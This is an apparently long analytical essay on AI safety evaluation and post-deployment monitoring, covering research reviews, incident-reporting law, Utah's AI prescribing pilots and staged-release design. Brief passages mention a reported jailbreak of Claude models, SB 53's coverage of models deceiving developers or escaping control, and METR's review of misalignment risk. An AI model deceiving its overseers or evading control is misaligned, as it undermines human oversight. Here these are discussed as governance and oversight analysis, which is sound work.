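One of their two examples is the dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. American officials cited a possible jailbreak, and an export-control order led Anthropic to suspend access until the government lifted the restrictions. The debate was mostly about model capabilities and risk thresholds, and Anthropic later published a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The government's procedure received much less discussion, although the government had set out no clear standard of evidence.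 Their other example is the Hugging Face break-in, where an independent investigation excluded governance from its scope even though it described several human decisions that had contributed to the break-in.

Both incidents began with a model that did something alarming or was said to be capable of it, so people understandably discussed the model. The incidents are better evidence of how dramatic events direct attention than of how published refusal rates do.

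### What researchers study

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 safety evaluations from January 2018 to December 2023. Most examined a model's output in isolation, and few looked at how people interact with AI or at its effects on society. Studies of wider effects were more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms, where an isolated output reveals little.

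Their review includes an example of how a convenient test can spread. Two datasets, Winogender and WinoBias, tested whether a program could work out whom a pronoun refers to, for example whether "she" means the doctor or the secretary. Developers then reused them as tests of bias in general. Researchers later defined bias in image generators as a link between gender and occupation too, even when they designed their tests from scratch. Of the 95 evaluations of bias and toxic content that Rauh and colleagues found, 23% measured this link. Far fewer covered traits such as age, religion and disability.

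This is good evidence that an existing measure can shape later research, but it doesn't show that tests of gender and occupation replaced tests of age bias. Without Winogender, researchers might have written better tests of bias, or they might not have written any.

Of the 791 measures of ethical qualities that Rismani and colleagues examined, about 90% concerned four of the 11 principles they looked for: fairness (46%), transparency (21%), privacy (14%) and trust (11%). The other seven, including sustainability, shared the remaining tenth. This suggests that researchers don't simply measure whatever is easiest to count, since electricity use is easy to count. Sustainability may have so few measures partly because researchers who study energy use don't describe their work as ethics.

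Although trust is harder to measure than electricity, researchers who cared about it seem to have found ways to measure it. There were 84 measures of trust, and 81 of them examined how people interact with a system's output.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 as research on safety or reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for keywords on risks that arise in use, including misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and risks in medical and financial settings. After they divided credit for joint papers, these topics accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

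Universities published more than twice as many papers overall as the companies, but the companies nearly matched them on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, with 24 papers to 28. The companies published 8 papers on misinformation, and the universities published 53. Accuracy is the topic most naturally measured as a rate per answer, so this fits the idea that countable problems get more attention. It fits a commercial explanation equally well, because customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

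The totals of 4% and 6% are probably too low. The keywords for effects on behaviour included "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", but a paper on loneliness or emotional reliance could easily contain none of them. The search also ended in March 2025, before several of the largest studies of chatbot users appeared. The search is therefore a better guide to which topics the companies favoured at the time than to how much research there is now.

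### A countable topic that lost attention

Reporting on AI's environmental costs offers a more direct test, because it has declined even though energy use is countable. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers published with new models. Each report got between 0 (no mention) and 3 (a detailed evaluation) on seven topics. The table gives the averages for models released in 2022 and in the first nine months of 2025, calculated from their quarterly scores:

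| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The mix of developers changed between the two periods, which could explain some of the decline. But reporting also declined within companies. Meta, for example, published detailed evaluations of bias for its early models but only vague remarks on the subject for the latest one in the study.

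Reuel and colleagues also scored 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. Outside evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. The real difference in quality is probably smaller, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic. A paper on bias was in the sample because it evaluated bias, but a developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out.

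To find out why developers report so little, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. Several of the reasons they heard were unrelated to measurement. One person said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because the subject had become "touchy" and they didn't want to look bad. Another said that the political climate had led their company to play down bias. That person also said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

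Other answers do support the idea that measurability matters. One interviewee thought sensitive content got more attention partly because people know how to measure it, while the other topics are "fairly nebulous and hard to measure." Reuel and colleagues conclude that some gaps, such as privacy and labour, exist because good methods are lacking, and that others, such as environmental costs, exist because developers choose not to report them. Ten interviews can't show how common each reason is, but difficulty of measurement is unlikely to explain the decline in environmental reporting, since developers had done it before.

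The study barely covers structural risk. It leaves out effects on inequality, the concentration of authority and the wider labour market because these depend on how people use a model. That is reasonable for a study of what developers can report at release, but it means a company could score 3 on all seven topics without examining any structural risk.

### Other reasons for neglect

Structural risks would probably be neglected even if no one published refusal rates, because they are expensive to study and outsiders often can't get the data. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold detailed logs of how people use their models but may face lawsuits if the logs reveal harm, so they have little reason to share them.

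Structural risks may also get less attention because no one is clearly responsible for them, whereas a flaw in a particular model is clearly the responsibility of the company that made it. Suppose a study of AI's effects on schools would cost $10 million. It would save the public $50 million and save each of five AI companies $3 million by helping them avoid mistakes. Together the companies would gain $15 million, but none would gain enough to justify paying for the study alone. A government could pay for it, if some department considered AI in schools its responsibility.

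People also disagree about what counts as harm. Everyone agrees that a model should not explain how to make nerve gas, but people disagree about whether a lawyer who no longer drafts contracts unaided has lost something important. A company could spend a million dollars studying that question and still have to argue about whether the result showed harm.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the emphasis on models partly to commercial incentives and partly to the influence of people who worry about existential risk, the risk that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. They think this leads researchers to look for danger in the model and pay less attention to how companies deploy it.

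If that is right, it counts against the simple version of the measurement argument. Nobody can count extinctions caused by AI, yet people decided the risk was important, and put research and money into it, long before standard tests for dangerous capabilities existed. Those tests do focus on what a single model can do, so measurability may have influenced how people studied the risk more than whether they studied it.

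Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also trace the neglect to beliefs. They write that many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, expect superintelligent AI to overcome whatever slows technology down, such as regulation and organisational habits. Someone who believes this has little reason to study how hospitals or courts adapt. Others want to protect existing institutions from disruption and so spend little time on how to reform them. Kapoor and colleagues think AI will be transformative, but at a pace set by people and organisations. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

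They are starting a research organisation to work on this, so they have an interest in calling it neglected, though the reviews by Rauh and Strauss also support that claim. Their plans include measuring specific benefits and harms of AI and studying labour market disruption, so they evidently see measurement as part of the answer.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will lower the cost of refusal tests faster than the cost of studying schools. A company that cared only about cost would then do even more testing relative to field research. But if a company could automate its tests, some of the people who used to run them could study schools instead.

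### When numbers create attention

Counting a problem can also draw attention to it. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning put the subject in the news, and Charlotin's database made invented citations much harder for courts to ignore. Both drew on individual conversations or filings, but people used them to discuss effects on a whole population or profession.

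The same has happened with deeper problems. The first international PISA results, published in 2001, showed that German pupils did worse than the average for rich countries and that their scores depended unusually strongly on their parents' background. The results caused a national argument and a series of school reforms. People had complained about inequality in German schools before, but the comparison made the complaint much harder to dismiss. Critics of PISA think it gives too much weight to a few subjects, and a measure that draws attention to one structural problem can draw it away from another.

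The effect of a safety statistic probably depends on how people use it. A regulator that asks for a refusal rate and considers its work done may not ask harder questions. But a statistic can also lead to better questions, as when a journalist sees that a model fails in 5% of conversations about self-harm and asks what happened to those users.

### How to tell crowding out from neglect

The reviews show that researchers have paid little attention to many effects of AI in use. They don't show that countable measures caused this, because that would require knowing how much attention those effects would have received without the measures.

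A share of papers, like the 4% and 6% that Strauss and colleagues report, can't show on its own whether popular benchmarks reduced or increased work on structural risks. Suppose a field grows over five years from 100 researchers to 400, and the number studying structural risks grows from 10 to 20. Their share has fallen from 10% to 5%, but their number has doubled. If 40 people would have studied structural risks without the benchmarks, the benchmarks crowded out half the work, but if only 15 would have, the benchmarks may have helped, perhaps by bringing in people who later moved on to harder questions.

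When a new benchmark becomes popular, researchers could track how much its users publish about effects on institutions before and after adopting it, and compare them with similar people who don't use it. If only the users began publishing less on the topic, that would suggest the benchmark had crowded out this work, although they may already have been losing interest in institutions.

An experiment would be more convincing. A foundation that funds 60 safety teams could offer 30 of them a prize for reducing attack success rates and give the other 30 the same amount of money with no target. All 60 would record how they spend their time. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that the teams offered the prize will do less unmeasured work, and that the reduction will be smaller if the money lets them hire. If those teams did as much work on structural risks as the others, that would be good evidence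 against crowding out, at least for incentives of that size.

AI companies could check part of this from their own records. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, the people who had studied it may have moved to tests of cyberattacks and biological weapons, moved to other work on persuasion, or carried on as before. Staff lists and budgets for the year before and the year after would show which, and whether any fall in work on persuasion coincided with a rise in work on the risks OpenAI still tracked. A fall without such a rise would look more like a loss of interest in persuasion than a shift of attention to those risks.

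## What would it take to monitor a deployment and not only its answers?

A company that moved staff from testing refusals to working on structural risks would still need a way to notice those risks in a system that millions of people use. Any monitoring scheme must specify who reports, what they record, what counts as a signal and who must act on it.

Dai and colleagues want people affected by an AI system to report problems to an organisation that looks for patterns in the reports, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to link data on how people use AI with data on what happens afterwards (*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, 2024). Williams and Scurrell propose three tiers of independent evaluation, organised by the user's stage of life (*The Watchtower Imperative*, 2026).

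| | Individual reporting | Linked government monitoring | Evaluation by stage of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | Users, their families and others affected | AI companies and the businesses that build on their models | Independent evaluators |
| What they record | Descriptions of problems, sometimes with transcripts | Use by industry, region and purpose, outages, incidents and social outcomes | Test results and real use, by age group |
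| What counts as a signal | More reports of one kind than expected | A link between use and an outcome | A departure from an age group's baseline, weighted by severity |
| Who acts | Whoever runs the scheme | Governments | The company, its regulator or a cybersecurity agency |

### What people can report

Suppose a hospital uses AI to write up doctors' appointments, and doctors report the mistakes they find. If many reports concern medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its doctors and complain to the supplier. The main advantage of asking people is that they can report problems nobody thought of beforehand.

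The reports have this effect only if someone combines them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation prompted by the complaints database, although researchers found troubling patterns when they analysed the complaints together. The staff of the American vaccine-reporting system, by contrast, look for unusually frequent side effects.

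Some groups complain more readily than others, and the analysis has to allow for that. Suppose 20% of a bank's loan applicants belong to a minority but send 40% of the complaints about its algorithm. Per applicant, they complain 2.7 times as often as the rest. If minority applicants who have a problem are at most 1.5 times as likely as other applicants to report it, they must have problems at least 1.8 times as often. Whoever does the analysis has to justify the 1.5 limit, because the conclusion depends on it.

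As with drugs, reports work best for harms that people readily connect to the cause. Dependence is harder to report because a user may not notice it, though a scheme could also accept reports from a partner or parent. Reports will mostly miss institutional change. For example, a job applicant who doesn't know that ten employers used the same model can't report it.

People can also flood a reporting scheme with false reports, as they do with online reviews. A company that runs its own scheme can keep the findings to itself, while an outside group can't change the system and may run out of money. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used reports from volunteers to show that YouTube recommended videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

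### What governments could link

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask the companies that run AI models how much each industry and region uses the models, what they use them for, and how many minutes a month the service is down. Governments could then compare this information with incident reports, surveys and economic statistics. If courts in one region used far more AI than courts elsewhere, and appeals rose only there, officials would have a reason to investigate.

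This proposal has the best chance of the three of detecting institutional change and shared dependence, because the company that runs a model can find out which software firms build on it. Linked data still don't show what would have happened without AI, since the courts that adopted it first may have been the ones whose backlogs were already growing.

The data are also sensitive. Users expect their chats to be private, and usage figures broken down by industry could show competitors where to find customers. Some use would also go uncounted, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without a large company seeing the traffic.

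Governments have since acted more on incidents than on links between use and outcomes. Companies have voluntarily published some data on use. Since 2025, for example, Anthropic has published figures on the use of Claude by country and occupation. A government could compare those with its own employment statistics, but it would learn little from one company's figures if most people in the country use other models.

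### Separate baselines for different ages

Williams and Scurrell argue that developers test their systems as if every user were a typical adult. They propose testing in tiers. First, simulated users of different kinds probe a system automatically. Then specialists, such as child psychologists and experts on ageing, investigate what the simulations find. Finally, evaluators monitor real use and compare each age group with its own baseline.

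Suppose teenagers make up 5% of users, and their average session doubles from 20 minutes to 40 while everyone else's stays at 20. The overall average rises only to 21 minutes, but monitoring that tracked teenagers separately would raise an alarm. Such monitoring could catch dependence and some loss of skill. It would probably miss an effect on a court or a labour market, because it tracks only users.

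Williams and Scurrell's rule for escalating findings may work against this aim. It gives severity more weight than the number of incidents, so one grave case triggers action where many minor ones would not. But slow harm often consists of many minor events. Elsewhere, they ask regulators to add up low-severity signals, and their scheme would need to do the same.

They also want to measure coverage, the share of combinations of age and vulnerability that have a test, a baseline and a threshold for action. Their table marks 15 combinations as needing special attention. A company could cover all 15 with poor tests and still score 100%. They acknowledge that audits can turn into rituals and that nobody has yet validated their categories.

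### What the law counts as an incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or benefits decisions, to report these incidents. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a similar duty since August 2025. Under the code of practice, they report a death within 10 days and serious harm to health within 15.

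The word "indirectly" means that some slow harms count. A suicide after six months of conversations with a chatbot could qualify, and so could thousands of small discriminatory decisions. A profession's loss of skill would qualify only if it led to one of the listed harms.

The larger obstacle is that a developer must report an incident only when it establishes or reasonably suspects that its system was the cause. Suppose heavy use of a companion chatbot raised the risk of severe depression by 20%, and 60,000 heavy users became severely depressed. About 10,000 of them would have stayed well without the chatbot. But the chance that the chatbot caused any one patient's depression is only one in six, so the developer might never have a case it had to report.

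California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by the loss of control or theft of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The 10,000 cases of depression would not count, because no single incident caused them.

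This limit reflects SB 53's focus on catastrophes, not a drafting error. Its 15-day reporting deadline does not suit a change that takes ten years. The EU Act is better suited to slow changes because it requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout a system's life. But that requirement is meant to check that the system still complies with the Act, and a system can comply while its users forget how to work without it.

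### Utah's prescribing pilot

Even in medicine, few developers plan to monitor their AI systems after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe topical acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

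If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the error rate. After 500 cases with no serious errors, the bound is 0.6%. That may be good enough for a cream. A pilot could also make each step depend on results, for example by moving on only if there was at most one serious error in 100 cases. A system with a 5% error rate would then pass about 4% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate about 74% of the time.

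These reviews compare the AI's decisions with a doctor's, so they are still per-interaction statistics. They can't show whether patients' skin improved, or whether a doctor would have noticed a suspicious mole during a visit that a patient skipped. Many acne creams contain antibiotics. If the pilot made these creams much easier to get, it could add to antibiotic resistance even if a doctor would have written every one of the prescriptions.

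The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month agreement with the company Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) requires Nolla to have an effective plan for monitoring risks and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. Nolla can share data with approved auditors, but must first remove patients' identities from individual records. This protects privacy, but auditors would be unable to match patients to later hospital visits unless someone linked the records before the identities were removed.

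An earlier Utah pilot shows that officials and doctors can disagree about who should have a say. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and reviewers then sample about 10%. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that strongly recommended suspending the pilot and complained that the board had learned of it late.

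The state replied the next day and kept the pilot going. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" when compared with the supervising clinicians' decisions. That is reassuring about the renewals themselves, but the Utah Department of Commerce also wants the pilots to provide data on AI's real-world impact before the state changes its laws permanently. Comparing the patients' health with that of similar people who renewed their prescriptions through a doctor would help measure that impact.

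### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer can check a company's reasoning as well as its data. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not base the conclusion on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

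The reason a deployment is safe determines what to monitor next. Developers should monitor the safeguards if safety depends on them, but should monitor the model's capabilities if it is safe only because those are limited. METR's judgment could stop holding with the next, more capable model, even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. METR got much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep secrets from other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on that question more than they can check it.

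In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of auditing such claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. That seems right if auditing means certifying the claims with confidence, but a reviewer can still find weak arguments, as METR did.

Outside reviews also cover the subjects the company chooses. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Even a perfect audit of those three subjects would not show whether schools or hospitals had come to depend on Claude.

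### A staged release with a stopping rule

Suppose a government plans to introduce a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim. It divides the country's 60 districts at random into three groups of 20, which get the chatbot in January, in July and in the following January. Until July, the 40 districts without the chatbot are the comparison group.

Before the release, the government publishes what it will measure. The main outcome is take-up, the share of entitled households that receive a benefit. The government estimates it from tax and payment records. This measure covers people who never use the chatbot, such as a pensioner who finds that the benefits office has closed its telephone line. The government also audits a random sample of decisions for errors, and every few months it gives staff practice cases with the chatbot switched off.

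Suppose that after six months take-up has risen from 70% to 71% in the January districts, and from 70% to 74% in the others because of a national publicity campaign. Then

estimated effect = (71 − 70) − (74 − 70) = −3 percentage points

Without the comparison group, officials might have credited the chatbot with a gain of one point. Its answers could all be accurate, and closed telephone lines could explain the whole loss.

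The government also needs to decide in advance how bad a result must be to stop the July release. Dolin and colleagues recommend setting the acceptable rate of false alarms for medical AI before monitoring begins. Their paper is about predictive systems, not chatbots, but the same approach works here.

Suppose changes in take-up normally differ between districts with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the estimated effect is then

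3 × √(1/20 + 1/40) ≈ 0.82 points

The government checks take-up and decision errors after three months and again after six, which gives it four chances of a false alarm. Dividing the total risk equally among the four tests gives these limits for take-up:

| Maximum total risk of a false alarm | Estimated fall that stops the release | Chance that one check catches a true fall of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
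| 5% | 1.8 points | 58% |
| 20% | 1.4 points | 79% |

Scientists often use the 5% standard, but here I would choose 20%, because a needless delay of a few months does less damage than a nationwide fall in take-up. Either rule would stop the release after a measured fall of 3 points.

The government should also name an official with the power to stop the release, preferably someone who did not choose the supplier. If officials wait for the results before deciding what counts as a failure, those who have already announced a national launch will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Managers might also try to improve their figures by handling easy claims first, which the audit of randomly chosen decisions would help catch.

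This design needs little private information because the government compares whole districts and never has to read anyone's chats or know who used the chatbot. If the tax and payment records already exist, the comparison also adds little to the cost of the release. The main drawback is the delay for people in the later districts, who lose out if the chatbot turns out to help.

Comparing districts would still miss some effects. If the chatbot prompts thousands of extra appeals and one national tribunal hears them all, the queue grows for every district and the comparison shows no difference. To detect this, the government would have to compare the tribunal's total backlog with earlier years. Staff could also lose skills, but this could take more than a year to appear, and by then every district would have the chatbot. Leaving five randomly chosen districts without it for another two years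 would preserve a small comparison group.

### When several suppliers are involved

People in the later districts could still ask ChatGPT or Claude about their benefits, so the staged release would measure what the official chatbot adds to the AI that people already use. A result near zero would not show that AI advice in general has no effect.

Dividing responsibility is even harder when systems cause harm together. In the case of the discharge letter whose last line never reached the family doctor, removing either the hospital's AI or the doctor's would have prevented the mistake. By the usual calculation, each is therefore responsible for 100% of the harm, and the shares add up to 200%.

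Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, suggest in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that developers track changes in a system's performance while the organisations that adopt it check its safety in daily work. They doubt that user complaints are enough for monitoring, and warn that it may be limited when different organisations hold data separately. This division of labour only partly suits the hospital example, because the hospital can see its own letters but not what the doctor's system does to them. Somebody, perhaps a regional health authority, would have to follow a sample of letters from start to finish.

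A health authority could also test the systems together before release by running the same letters with neither system, with each one alone and with both. If the error appeared only with both, the authority would know that the combination caused it and could ask for a change to either system. Ten systems have 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, so the authority would have to choose which to test, probably starting with pairs where one system reads what the other has written.
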